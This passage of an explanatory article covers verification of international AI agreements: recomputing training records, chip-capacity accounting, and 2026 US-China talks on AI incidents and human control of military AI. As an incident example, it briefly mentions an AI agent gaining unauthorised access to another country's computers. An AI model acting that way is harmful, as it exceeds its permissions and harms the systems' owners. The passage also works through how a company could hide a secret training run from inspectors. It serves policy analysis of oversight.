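Under START I, American analysts could check a telemetry tape against a recording they had made without anyone's permission. No comparable signal leaves a data centre, so an inspector needs another way to check that the company's records are genuine and complete.

Recomputation is in some ways a better check on the records a company does supply than interception was on missile tests. American listeners usually missed the start of a flight, and no one could fire the same missile again to see what it would have transmitted. An inspector can repeat any part of a training run, including parts nobody outside the company observed at the time.

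Checking that the records are complete is much harder, because a company could supply a perfect record of one training run and say nothing about a second. Baker and colleagues propose accounting for all the computing capacity. If inspectors know how many chips a site has, and the declared work would have kept all of them fully occupied, the site had no capacity left for undeclared work.

Counting the chips is easier than accounting for what they did, because nobody can say exactly how efficient a training run should have been. For the count, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as something governments could do now, although it takes a lot of labour and can't monitor continuously.

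The 100 MW site from the earlier example shows the problem. Its 71,400 chips run for 90 days, and the company declares that they achieved 35 per cent of their maximum speed. If they really achieved 45 per cent, they finished the declared run in 70 days. That leaves 20 days for a secret run of

$$71{,}400 \times 10^{15} \times 0.45 \times (20 \times 86{,}400) \approx 5.6 \times 10^{25}$$

operations, nearly 30 per cent of the size of the declared one. Every chip is present, and every record the company supplied about the model's training is true, apart from how long the run took. Timestamps on the hashes would expose this version of the trick, but the company could defeat them by running both jobs side by side for the whole 90 days.

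Sensors beside the chips could help expose the second job. But Kimpson's method relies on a clean recording of the permitted work, and that recording would need an independent check.

| Way of cheating | Independent check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Altering a record after the run | Hashes that the other side already holds | The record may have been false from the start |
| Declaring false code or training data | Repeating random intervals of the run | Small falsifications, and rounding differences that hide them |
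| Training a second model at a declared site | Chip counts, sensors and network taps | Uncertainty about how efficient the declared work was |
| Training at an undeclared site | Satellites, records of chip sales, informants | Small or scattered sites |

Even good sensors would differ from an intercepted broadcast, because a country that left an AI agreement could disconnect them. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, the United States could still point its antennas at Russian missile tests, even if it couldn't read all of the telemetry. Disconnecting the inspectors' sensors would be a clear warning, but the other side would then have to rely on satellites and spies again.

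### The case for trying and the case against

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sources of evidence: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Advocates don't claim that any single method is reliable, but combining them raises the chance of detection. If two of these sources were really independent and each had a 50 per cent chance of revealing a secret data centre, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 75 per cent. A third would raise it to about 88 per cent.

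The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the methods are independent. A government that can build a secret data centre can also staff it with loyal people, watch their families and buy the chips through front companies. Good security would therefore defeat several methods at once. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that whistleblower programmes depend on the number and loyalty of the people involved. Large projects are harder to keep secret, since thousands of people are harder to vet than fifty.

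A second argument for starting now is that political interest can arrive suddenly, while hardware takes years to develop. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the 11 September 2001 attacks as shocks that led rivals to cooperate fairly quickly. If an AI disaster had the same effect, governments could use only the tools already built and tested.

Sceptics can reply that the tools would measure the wrong thing, since a count of operations does not show whether a model is dangerous. Baker and colleagues agree that writing effective rules is a separate, unsolved problem. Their plan largely leaves out small-scale use, though they admit that a frontier model may do harm without mass deployment.

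A device that records everything a data centre sends could also help a government steal secrets or control what people do with AI. Hashes and secure facilities are meant to prevent theft, but they don't prevent a government from using the system against its own companies and citizens. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

Both sceptics and advocates of an AI agreement can cite competition between the United States and China. Cankaya and colleagues quote Vice President JD Vance, who was asked about pausing dangerous AI development and wondered whether China would pause too. A sceptic can take this as a reason not to pursue agreements. An advocate can answer that verification is meant to show whether China has paused.

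The sceptics have the stronger case about any treaty that governments might sign soon. Baker and colleagues themselves expect that a determined state could get around the chip-based methods, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. The research is still worth doing, because engineers could build and attack a prototype gateway in a few months and find out whether the idea works.

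### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

The first official US-Chinese talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought diplomats who wanted the United States to lift its controls on chip exports.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent left export controls out when he proposed the system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026. The Chinese commerce ministry described the AI discussion as part of that month's trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

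Five days later, at the end of a summit in Washington between Trump and Xi, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the dialogue was for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and that the two countries would also set up a channel for AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed both points.

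In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, in The Straits Times). This could eventually help with verification, since countries would need common tests before they could agree on what a model must pass. But exchanging methods would not by itself let either side check the other's results.

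These announcements do not mention limits on training runs, exchanges of training records, inspections of data centres or a ban on concealing them. The incident channel comes closest to a duty to share information, but it relies on each government to report on itself. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says both countries would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and then have to agree on which incidents to pass on.

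The other country could check some incident reports. Triolo's likely example is an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in that country. The victim would then have its own records of the break-in to compare with the report, much as American analysts had their intercepts. If an accident stayed inside a company's data centre, the other country would have nothing to compare with the report.

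After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be difficult even with good intelligence, because an attack that a human approved can look exactly like one that a machine launched alone.

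A more ambitious deal looks unlikely. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. That same week, his Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that U.S.-China relations would allow.

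Carnegie rejects the most obvious trade, in which the United States would relax its chip controls in return for Chinese promises on AI safety. Baker and colleagues suggest that the United States instead sell more chips and verify how the buyers use them. That would give China a reason to accept monitoring, but the verification would depend on the same devices that nobody has yet shown to be secure.
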